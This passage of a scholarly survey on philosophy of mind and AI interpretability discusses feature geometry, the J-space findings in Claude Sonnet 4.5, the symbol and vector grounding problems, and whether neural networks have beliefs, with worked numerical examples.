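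The seven days are arranged much like the five features in the pentagon, but the overlap between neighbours has a different role. In the pentagon, it is noise that the network has to remove, and the features could trade places without loss. In the circle, Monday is close to Tuesday because one follows the other. A researcher cannot tell the two cases apart from the shape alone and has to find out what later layers do with it.

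Other quantities lie on curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position on a curve, and compares it with the line's maximum width to determine when to start a new line. Circles and curves still allow features to combine by addition, so they count only against the claim that every feature has a single direction. A small recurrent network that Csordás and colleagues studied in 2024 is a clearer exception, because it stored the items in a sequence at different magnitudes, and only an item's magnitude showed its position.

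### The same picture from two networks

All of these methods assume that a trained network has some orderly structure to find. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared pairs of small networks that draw a picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people picked images they liked and software bred new networks from the ones that drew those images, over many generations. The researchers trained the other to draw the same picture using gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights to reduce error.

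The two networks produced nearly identical images of a skull, but changing their weights had different effects. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted several parts of the picture at once. The evolved network also used the skull's symmetry, whereas the trained one seemed to draw the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues called the trained network's structure fractured because it split up information that belongs together, and entangled because it mixed things that should be independent.

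The experiment shows that good output does not establish good internal structure, but it is weaker evidence about language models. The network was trained on only one picture, so a general representation of faces would have helped it little, while a language model is trained on an enormous variety of text. One would also expect superposition to produce disorder among single weights, so such disorder does not prove that a network's directions are disordered. Kumar and colleagues presented the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

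### Concepts a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later, rather than those that best reconstruct its activations. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, begins with a tiny change to the activation vector at one layer. The researchers calculate how this would change the final layer's vector, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand pieces of text:

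J = average of (change in final vector ÷ change in vector at this layer)

J is a table of numbers because a vector has many components. Multiplying J by the weights that turn the final vector into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging matters because a direction might lead to the word "spider" in one odd context without generally being connected with it. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that one can build from a few of these directions, usually at most 25.

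One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time.

The researchers then compared the J-space with everything else. They obtained concept vectors without using the lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and tried swapping each part separately.

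| | Part in the J-space | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a concept vector's variance | 6–7% | About 93% |
| Swap changed which item the model said it had thought of | 59% | 5% |
| Share of variance, for an unspoken step in reasoning | 10–15% | 85–90% |
| Swap changed the answer that depended on that step | 61% | 28% |

In the second row, a swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. The 28% in the last row fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space in later layers.

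Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also broke lines in about the right places when it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was, and changing them changed the answer.

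So a model can use information that is not currently in a form it can report. This does not show that the model could never report it, since the count entered the J-space as soon as a question required it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) mentions a better candidate for information a model cannot report, which is how it adds two numbers. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that a model's description of its addition method has little to do with the method it actually uses.

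Sometimes one property seems to have two vehicles. When the model read a past-tense sentence, a probe that excluded the J-space registered the tense strongly, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When the model was told to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, "past" rose in the ranking, while the probe's reading hardly changed. The question of where the model represents tense therefore has no single answer, because one state helps to choose the next verb and another helps to name the tense. On Shea's theory, the two states might even differ in content, because they contribute to different tasks.

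The lens covers only concepts whose names are single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". The researchers cannot interpret some of its readings. Something missing from the J-space may therefore still be reportable. The original study examined only one company's models, although the published commentary includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on a model with public weights.

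### Smolensky's hypothesis and the remainder

Smolensky would be wrong about language models if features with ordinary names, such as "spider", gave a complete account of their processing. Existing accounts fall well short of that:

- The 2024 autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in one layer unexplained.
- In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of a model with units they could interpret. The substitute gave the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time.
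- The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, and at most about 15% of the features found by an autoencoder were aligned with it.

These figures measure different things, and none of them measures how much of the processing remains unexplained. The swaps showed that a small part of the variance can have most of the effect on a network's output.

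Someone who expects ordinary names to be enough can say that the research is unfinished. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found units for only about 60% of them. A larger dictionary would presumably have included the rest. A defender of Smolensky can cite a 2024 study by Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, who found that larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. If the remainder were only rare features not yet found, one might expect the difficult passages to change more as the dictionary grew.

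Many of the features that do have names don't support Smolensky's opponents either. Gurnee and colleagues give examples from outside the J-space, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation and the variable in a loop that counts down. We can describe these in English, but hardly anyone consciously thinks "first digit of a page range" while reading a citation. They resemble the phonetic features in the past-tense network, which Smolensky placed at the subconceptual level. A complete account in terms of such features would support him, except that the features belong to directions instead of single units.

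His view that a concept's pattern changes with its context, as in the coffee example, is less well supported. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country's direction for another's in prompts about capitals, languages and other facts, and the same swap gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 cases. A country's direction therefore works much like a symbol that keeps its identity wherever it occurs. But the same kind of swap failed in all 48 cases with number words, either because the model calculates with small numbers in some other way or because it doesn't use the directions for their names.

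The strongest evidence for Smolensky is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on nameable concepts to answer questions that take several steps, but much less to continue or classify text. This division resembles his distinction between deliberate reasoning and intuition. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on simple classification hardly changed.

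This agreement is limited because the researchers cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need it, which would make part of the agreement true by definition. Still, the results fit Smolensky's view better than they fit the view that ordinary concepts explain everything a model does. They also show that such concepts can be real causes inside a network, as Carol Cleland argued against him in 1988.

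### Whether a meaningful direction is a symbol

The direction for "spider" looks like a symbol in Chalmers's sense, since it has a meaning and later layers compute with it to find the number of legs. If that were enough to make it a symbol, a large part of a language model would be symbolic.

However, the network's basic operations apply to units, which matters when those operations are non-linear. Suppose a network with the pentagon's five directions sets negative activations to zero. Feature C, at (−0.81, 0.59), becomes (0, 0.59), which does not point along any of the five directions. To predict this result, one needs the values of the two units, not just the fact that C is active. Smolensky pointed out in 1986 that a description in terms of patterns is as exact as one in terms of units in a linear network, but generally not in a non-linear one.

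This does not settle whether language models are subsymbolic, because Chalmers's definition also depends on whether a higher-level symbolic description is available. Here that would mean rules, stated in terms of directions, that capture everything the network does. Some of what the network does remains unexplained, which is a reason to doubt that such rules exist, so language models still count as subsymbolic.

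Some of the processing does look discrete. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other, and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. A LISP program is similar in that it has no atom that is partly ELEPHANT and partly APPLE. Dehaene and colleagues note that activity in the J-space is concentrated on a few directions at a time, as they would expect of a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. But a network could settle on one of two patterns without having symbols, just as the network that described rooms settled on a typical bathroom.

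A symbol system must also combine its symbols. If the directions for "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the lens shows which concepts are present but not how they are related. The same was true of Fodor and Pylyshyn's network with one unit each for John, loving and the girl. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well impose further structure, such as roles or relations, that their method cannot detect.

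## Whether a text-trained network represents the world, 1990 to now

The direction for "spider" helps a language model correctly output how many legs a spider has. It could do this by representing spiders, or by representing only the word "spider" and the words that tend to appear near it. If a model has learned only from text, it is hard to see how any of its states could be about the animals themselves.

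### From symbols to vectors

In 1990 Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and raised it for symbolic programs. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, without already knowing any language. Every entry explains characters with more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. A symbolic program seemed to be in the same position, because its symbols would depend on the people interpreting them for their meaning. Harnad was building on Searle's Chinese room argument about understanding, but he asked how symbols get their meaning, and he was hopeful about a solution. He proposed connecting symbols to representations of how objects look and of the features that distinguish one category from another, which he expected neural networks to supply.

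In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argued that language models do not solve the symbol grounding problem just by being neural networks. A vector that summarises patterns among words seems no more connected with the world than a symbol is. They called this new version of the problem the vector grounding problem.

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrated this problem with a story that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts it and sends the replies itself. The octopus cannot connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller predicted that it would fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubted this, since language models already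 gave plausible answers to such questions. But even perfect answers might have meaning only for the people reading them.

### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different relations, which Coelho Mollo and Millière separate as follows:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects with the representation of a dog |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
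| Relational | Representations of related words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker in the conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A store of information about dogs |

In "The Vector Grounding Problem", Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Harnad's own solution, sensorimotor grounding, connects one representation of dogs with another. It doesn't solve the problem, because what makes the second representation about dogs also needs explaining. The same objection applies to grounding a representation in another speaker's thoughts or in database entries.

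Another difficulty for relational grounding is that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally coherent, so something outside the network has to explain why a particular one fits our world. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a possible exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of relations to other expressions. But "and" doesn't refer to anything, so the exception doesn't help explain how a word like "dog" refers to dogs.

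### Reference inherited from speakers

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others. Saul Kripke explained names in a similar way. Someone names a person, others pick up the name, and later speakers refer to that person through the chain, even if they know almost nothing about the person.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, applied this idea to language models. A model learns from strings that people produced while talking about things. When a model outputs "Nixon", the word belongs to a chain that leads back to Nixon, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for it to refer to him. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts.

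However, a causal chain is not always enough. Kripke also required that someone who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who calls a pet "Napoleon" is not talking about the emperor. Establishing that a language model has such an intention is at least as hard as establishing that its words refer.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history does not generally ground its reference. The objection draws on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing is the case rather than another. A train's route, for example, may explain why its passengers come from Leeds rather than York without explaining why it carries passengers at all. Likewise, "water" refers to H2O rather than to the compound on Putnam's imaginary planet because H2O is part of the word's history, but that history might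 not explain why the word refers to anything.

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) object from an internalist position, which explains meaning by what is inside a speaker. On that view, a chain leading back to the mathematician Peano would not by itself settle what "Peano" means.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument covers only words. A photocopy of a newspaper report can be about Nixon even though nothing inside the photocopier represents him. To show that a model's activation vectors are about the world, one has to say more about what happens inside the model.

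Coelho Mollo and Millière think the chain of speakers supplies part of what a text-trained network needs to represent the world. Human language is shaped by people's dealings with the world, so states that depend on patterns in text can carry indirect information about the things people wrote about. Iwan Williams raises a difficulty with this in a footnote to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). People often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby.

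### Functions acquired in training

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. As in other teleosemantic theories, the function determines what counts as an error.

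Most language models first learn to predict the next token. Williams explains with an example why this does not obviously give them the function of tracking facts. Suppose that Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people had heard about it. Most texts would still name Warsaw as the capital. The success of the answer "Warsaw" would then depend on the task:

| Task | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" |
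|---|---|---|
| Predict what people are likely to write | Succeeds | Fails |
| Say which city is the capital | Fails | Succeeds |

Training on prediction rewards likely words, whether or not the resulting statement is true. But many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and people rank them by standards that often include truthfulness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model thereby acquires the function of producing true statements, and that internal states which help it do so acquire the function of carrying information about the world. Williams agrees that such training can give a model tasks that involve truth.

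But the raters can only reward answers they believe. If they had not heard about Kraków either, they would reward "Warsaw". Training might therefore have selected the model's states for agreeing with raters, not for matching the facts. Agreeing with raters and matching the facts usually coincide, just as flies usually coincide with small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat. The raters' approval is also a more immediate cause of the change in the weights than the location of Poland's government is. But the raters approve of most true answers because those answers are true, and a theory that ignored this would leave out much of why the model succeeds.

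Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. One reason to doubt that human feedback solves it is that the training relies on the raters' connection with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's discussion of uranium provides a reply, which is that a representation can get its content through other people and still have that content. This answers the objection about relying on raters, but it leaves open whether the network represents the facts or the raters' opinions.

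Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's work, pointed out that engineers also tune simple control devices until they work, and asked what makes a language model different. Coelho Mollo and Millière may not need a large difference, since they do not claim that a system whose states have content must have a mind or understand anything.

In a summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that predicts legal moves in a board game can do better if its states track the board, so training may select those states for tracking it. The Othello experiments support this. Legal moves depend on the board and don't need a rater to judge them, whereas what people write about Poland depends partly on their opinions.

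Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 paper also considers a temporary kind of learning. A prompt can contain a few examples of a task, such as colour names with their numerical codes, and the model may then do the task for new colours without any change to its weights. They think such a prompt can set a standard of success that depends on the world. The resulting function would last only while the model processed the prompt.

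### The same weights without the history

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment shows a drawback of making content depend on history. Lightning turns a tree in a swamp into a double of Davidson, which goes to his house, seems to greet his friends, and writes articles on philosophy. Davidson held that the double could not recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and could not mean anything by "house", because it had never learned the word.

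A similar case can be constructed for a language model, whose weights are a file of numbers. Suppose that a computer fault fills a second file with random numbers that happen to match the first exactly. The two models would give the same answers to every prompt, and every probe and intervention would have the same results on both. On a strictly historical theory, the trained model might represent Warsaw while the accidental one represented nothing. An ordinary copy of the trained model doesn't raise this problem, because its weights come from the original's training.

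As Landau and Keren point out, the case matters for artificial systems because they did not evolve biologically. Shea's answer, that Swampman would acquire content over time, is harder to apply to the accidental model, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. To acquire content, the model would need further training, or people would have to keep using it because its answers had proved helpful.

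One could also determine a model's functions by what people use it for now. The two files would then have the same content whenever people used them for the same job. But content could change while the model stayed the same. A state might represent the capital of Poland when a student asked about geography, but only a likely word when a novelist used the model to imitate an ill-informed character.

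Someone who thinks representation depends on history can accept the original verdict. The trained model's states fit the world because of its training, while the accidental model's states fit it by luck. This difference matters for explaining why the states are reliable. It seems less important for explaining how the model arrives at "Warsaw" today, since that explanation is the same for both models.

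### Colours, places and dates

Structural correspondence might connect a model's present states with the world. The best-known evidence concerns colours. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA prompts containing colour terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and recorded the activation vectors. They compared these with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-coordinate system designed so that the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar vectors. Two methods of comparison gave a modest but statistically significant match, although the models had learned from text alone.

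In 2022 Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour names with codes for their amounts of red, green and blue, then asked it for the codes of other colours, and it did well. They also drew small grids with text characters and gave the model examples of a few spatial terms. GPT-3 could apply what it had learned to related terms and even to rotated grids, but smaller models could not. The result with rotated grids is more interesting, because a model that only repeated the usual associations of "left" and "north" should have had trouble with them.

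For places and dates, researchers have mostly used linear probes that calculate a number, such as a latitude, instead of choosing a label. In a made-up network with two units, the vector for "Warsaw" might be (0.5, −0.2) and the probe's weights 80 and −60:

latitude = 80 × 0.5 − 60 × (−0.2) = 52

Warsaw is at about 52 degrees north, so the probe is right.

Liétard and colleagues (2021) found that several models encoded geographic coordinates and shared borders between countries better than chance, and that larger models did better. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of place and time in Llama 2 and Pythia models. Events mentioned in prompts tended to fall in chronological order along one dimension of the models' activity.

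The finding that larger models do better should be treated with caution, because a larger network has more opportunities for its activations to match a property by accident. Landau and Keren draw this broader lesson from a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which concerned similarity between models. For probes, control tasks and new examples can reveal accidental matches, but they don't show which of several real matches the model uses.

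### What a correspondence has to do

Williams argues that a correspondence between a model's states and the world can give those states content about the world only if the model exploits it. People use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a model's vectors for those words correspond to patterns in language as well as to the colours themselves. The model might exploit only the correspondence with language and match the colours as a side effect.

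Williams takes two conditions from Shea. First, the model's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states. Second, the correspondence must help explain the model's success at its task. Distances in a frog's neural activity might match distances among remote asteroids, and the frog might even use those neural distances, but the match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

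Some evidence supports the first condition. Merullo and colleagues (2024) studied how language models name capitals and found that certain layers add a particular vector to the activation. They took the vector that moved the model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. "China" then often led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". If Poland were (5, 1) and Warsaw (6, 4), the vector would be (1, 3), and adding it to China at (2, 0) would give (3, 3) for Beijing. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it raised the right city in the model's ranking without changing the answer. Williams speculates that models might also calculate the difference between one country and its capital and apply it to another.

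In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one country's direction for another's in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The facts the model gave, such as the capital, usually changed to match the new country, which shows that the direction affects later processing. But the exchanges did not change how the countries were arranged, so they did not test whether the model uses that arrangement.

For the second condition, Williams proposes altering an activation space to match either the world or the statistics of language more closely. The two sometimes come apart. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. Hypothetical results for a model trained to give true answers might be:

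| Change to the activation space | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Closer match with actual capitals | 88% |
| Closer match with how words occur together | 81% |

These results would suggest that the model relies on the correspondence with actual capitals. For a model trained only to predict text, the researcher should instead measure how much probability it gives to the words people write. Such a model could still represent the facts if doing so helped it predict text. To imitate someone who knows little geography, it might first identify the real capital and then choose a likely mistake.

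The closest experiment is by Chen and colleagues (2023), who used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activation for a city towards or away from the value that the probe associated with its true location. Pushing it away made the models considerably worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only slightly. The researchers thought this might be because the models were already close to their best performance.

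Williams finds two weaknesses in Chen and colleagues' result as evidence that the models represent the world. Both models had learned only by prediction, but they were scored on whether their answers were true. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the effect they found with the effect of changing how closely the models' internal structure matches the statistics of language. Williams therefore concludes that text-based models might represent the world, but that nobody has yet shown that they do so by exploiting a structural correspondence with it.

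Representing language and representing the world may not be clearly opposed, since the world gives language much of its structure. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that people's practice of referring to things leaves traces in the relations among words, which training can turn into stable numerical relations. This would explain how a model that cannot see gets information about colours. But where usage and fact disagree, as they might about Australia's capital, one still has to find out whether the model's states are supposed to match the usage or the fact.

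### What images, tools and action add

Many current models take in images as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its representations of words would be richly connected to sights, sounds and movements. But it would still be predicting records of other people's lives, just as a language model predicts other people's text. The additional information about the world in its data should make it more capable, but would not settle whether its states were about the things recorded or about patterns in the recordings.

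Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't settle whether the model represents the world either. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks down a request for help with a spilled drink into simpler tasks, such as finding a sponge, which a robot then carries out. The robot's movements do not change the functions the model's states had when its training ended.

Action matters more when it is part of the training. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which learn from images, text, information about the robot's own body and records of movements. If training keeps an internal state because it helps the robot put a cup on a shelf, success depends on where the cup ends up rather than on what anyone writes about it. This is the strongest case so far for an internal state having a function that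 involves the world. It applies less clearly to a robot trained only to imitate recorded movements, because that robot, like a text-trained network, learns to predict a record.

A model may use tools to search for information, run programs and store notes outside its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content then belongs to the model, to one component, or to the whole system over a period of time. They suggest that different parts might have acquired their contents in different ways. They also warn that a model's contents may not match human concepts, even if it learned from human data. For instance, a state useful for choosing a robot's grip might group objects in a way that no language has a word for.

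### Whether the theories presuppose representation

All these accounts try to explain content in terms of something more basic. Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that the main theories do not explain how a system first comes to represent anything. This differs from Harnad's problem of how to connect symbols, which he takes as given, with something else.

Wu distinguishes three kinds of state: those that carry information, as smoke does about fire; statistical encodings, such as a network's activation vectors; and what Wu calls content-manipulable representations. A content-manipulable representation is directed at something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and it can be wrong by the system's own standard. Wu allows that other theories may reasonably call simpler states representations too.

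Wu examines five approaches, including teleosemantics and the language of thought. Wu accepts that natural selection does not presuppose representation. But teleosemantics also requires something downstream that uses the selected state to guide behaviour. According to Wu, this already describes a system organised to use content. To explain how that organisation arose, the theory will appeal to further organisation of the same kind, and so on. Saying that the organisation is innate only moves the question to the animal's ancestors. A satisfactory theory would have to describe the system before the change without assuming representation, and make the change itself intelligible.

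One reply draws on the theories themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a theory of content may rely only on states and processes that do not already have meaning, and the charger robot case seems to meet this requirement. At first the robot's hidden unit only turns the wheels one way or the other. Feedback then strengthens the connections behind turns that happen to lead to the charger, until the unit represents the charger's position by Shea's standard. The downstream use is the turning of the wheels, which do not need to be sensitive to content beforehand.

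Wu could answer that this physical story does not explain why the unit counts as a representation, but that is what a teleosemantic theory proposes to explain. One can reject the proposal, as Hutto and Myin do, without finding it circular. Wu compares teleosemantic theories to explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication. The comparison is unfair because the robot's unit did not need content before feedback could select it.

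Wu could also say that the robot's unit is too simple to be the kind of representation at issue. This is a better answer, since a system that turns towards a charger cannot reason about absent chargers or combine the idea of a charger with other ideas. Wu's complaint would then be that the theories do not explain how simple representations develop into more flexible ones, which is close to the problem Cussins set himself. That would be a serious gap, but it is different from presupposing representation from the start.

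Wu uses language models to illustrate the difference between statistical encodings and the richer kind of representation, without claiming to prove that the models lack the latter. The examples include studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse when a problem's logical structure no longer matched the usual associations of its words. Those studies tested particular models, which newer ones have since overtaken. People also reason worse when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion, so this kind of failure does not show that a system has only statistical encodings.

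## Whether networks have beliefs, 1990 to now

A language model that names Warsaw as the capital of Poland may represent this fact without believing it. People keep their beliefs while asleep or busy with something else, and use them when they become relevant. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked whether a neural network could contain states of this kind. They argued that if human memory works like certain networks, people have no beliefs. Ramsey's later job-description challenge concerned representation in general.

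### Beliefs as separate states

People ordinarily explain behaviour by what someone believes and wants. Philosophers call the understanding behind these explanations folk psychology, and Ramsey and colleagues treated it as a theory that could be false. On this theory, beliefs are separate states that have meanings and can cause actions and other beliefs, a set of claims they named propositional modularity. A proposition is what a "that"-clause expresses, such as that dogs have fur.

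Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. He could not have had this belief without many others about cars and refrigerators, but he can lose it without losing them.

Beliefs can also be active one at a time. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief alone that the butler is lying. Folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about whether Clouseau used one of these beliefs or both.

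Many earlier computer models of memory store each proposition separately. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node with links to the concepts involved. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and can see whether it was active when the program answered a question.

### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, that stores information differently. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight digits of the input stood for an animal and the other eight for a feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They used backpropagation to train the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs"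 and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

Each answer depends on many of the network's 68 connections, and each connection contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network represents any one proposition. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the information that dogs have fur played a role when the network answered a question about fish.

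They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. Folk psychology treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a psychological kind, about which there can be laws. But the networks that store this information seemed to have nothing in common that could be described in terms of units and weights.

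Two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn exactly the same propositions, so the widespread differences between networks A and B do not show how a network stores the seventeenth proposition. The argument about shared connections does not depend on comparing A and B.

Ramsey and colleagues claimed that if human memory works like Network A, then eliminativism, the view that beliefs do not exist, is true. They did not claim that memory works this way. A theory can be wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. But chemists decided that phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, did not exist, because nothing in the new chemistry was sufficiently like it. Ramsey and colleagues thought that the case of beliefs would be more like that of phlogiston than that of the planets.

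### Looking for the beliefs elsewhere

Several people, including Cussins, suggested that the network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity on its hidden units when it receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such patterns do not last. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. A network does have a lasting disposition to produce each pattern. But all its dispositions depend on the same weights, so we can't say that one disposition was active in a particular inference and another was not.

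The philosopher Andy Clark compared the two kinds of storage to slips of paper in a drawer and pots of coloured ink emptied into a vat of water. One can take out a single slip, but not a single colour. He nevertheless thought that a network with the second kind of storage could have beliefs. Calvo Garzon (1999) explains in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* that Clark appealed to a higher level of description. NETtalk's weights are as mixed up as Network A's, but the activity of its hidden units still forms clusters for vowels and consonants.

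The appeal to clusters is a good answer to the argument about kinds, because networks with different weights can have similar clusters, as Laakso and Cottrell later found. It helps less with the Clouseau example, because a cluster does not show which stored information produced the patterns in it. Calvo Garzon defended eliminativism against Clark by questioning whether the higher-level states cause anything.

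Clark also proposed a test for causes that does not require finding a separate state. Under this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would not have phoned without believing there had been a crash, but would have phoned without believing that cats have fur. Stich objected in *Do True Believers Exist?* that the test fails when someone has more than one sufficient reason. If Clouseau actually used his belief about the train, he might still have reached the same conclusion without it by remembering that the hotel was closed. The test would then wrongly imply that his belief about the train was not a cause.

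Stich had meanwhile come to doubt eliminativism for another reason. Even if folk psychology says many false things about beliefs, it doesn't follow that beliefs don't exist. If "belief" refers only to something that fits nearly everything folk psychology says, a few mistakes are enough to show that there are no beliefs. But if it refers to whatever kind of state people have been trying to talk about, beliefs could exist even if folk psychology were almost entirely wrong about them, and one could equally say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich thought that no theory of reference was correct for such cases, and concluded that eliminativism was probably neither true nor false.

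Other philosophers denied that folk psychology is committed to separate inner states. Bogdan (2015) describes it as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people that assumes no particular design for the mind. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics does not support our ordinary idea of solid objects, but this does not imply that there are no tables. These replies work only if people can give up the assumption about Clouseau without giving up the idea that they have beliefs. That seems possible, since a detective may be convinced even if he cannot tell which clue convinced him.

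### Editing a single fact

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that a network might store propositions separately in some way that nobody had noticed, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers have since looked for something like it in language models. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the best-known attempt, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

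1. Give the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which it answers "Paris", and record its activations.
2. Run it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer answers "Paris".
3. Restore the original activations in one place at a time, and see where this brings "Paris" back.

Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those in the last layer, just before the model produces its answer. Researchers could then adjust the weights of that middle layer until the model output "Rome". The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower, so the change affected more than one sentence.

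But two studies from the same year found that such edits were fragile. An edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", although a person who had changed their mind about where the tower was could easily do so. The method also seemed to depend on words more than concepts, since the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately. This evidence suggests that researchers had changed something narrower than a belief.

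Successfully editing a fact would not show that the fact has its own weights. In a made-up layer with two inputs and one output, a positive output means Paris and a negative one means Rome. The Eiffel Tower's input vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the Louvre's is (0.8, −0.6). Adding the two vectors gives the weights (1.4, 0.2), which produce an output of 1 for each building. Subtracting twice the Eiffel Tower's vector from these weights gives (0.2, −1.4) and moves the tower to Rome.

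| Building | Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −1 |
| Louvre | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| Notre-Dame | (1, 0) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

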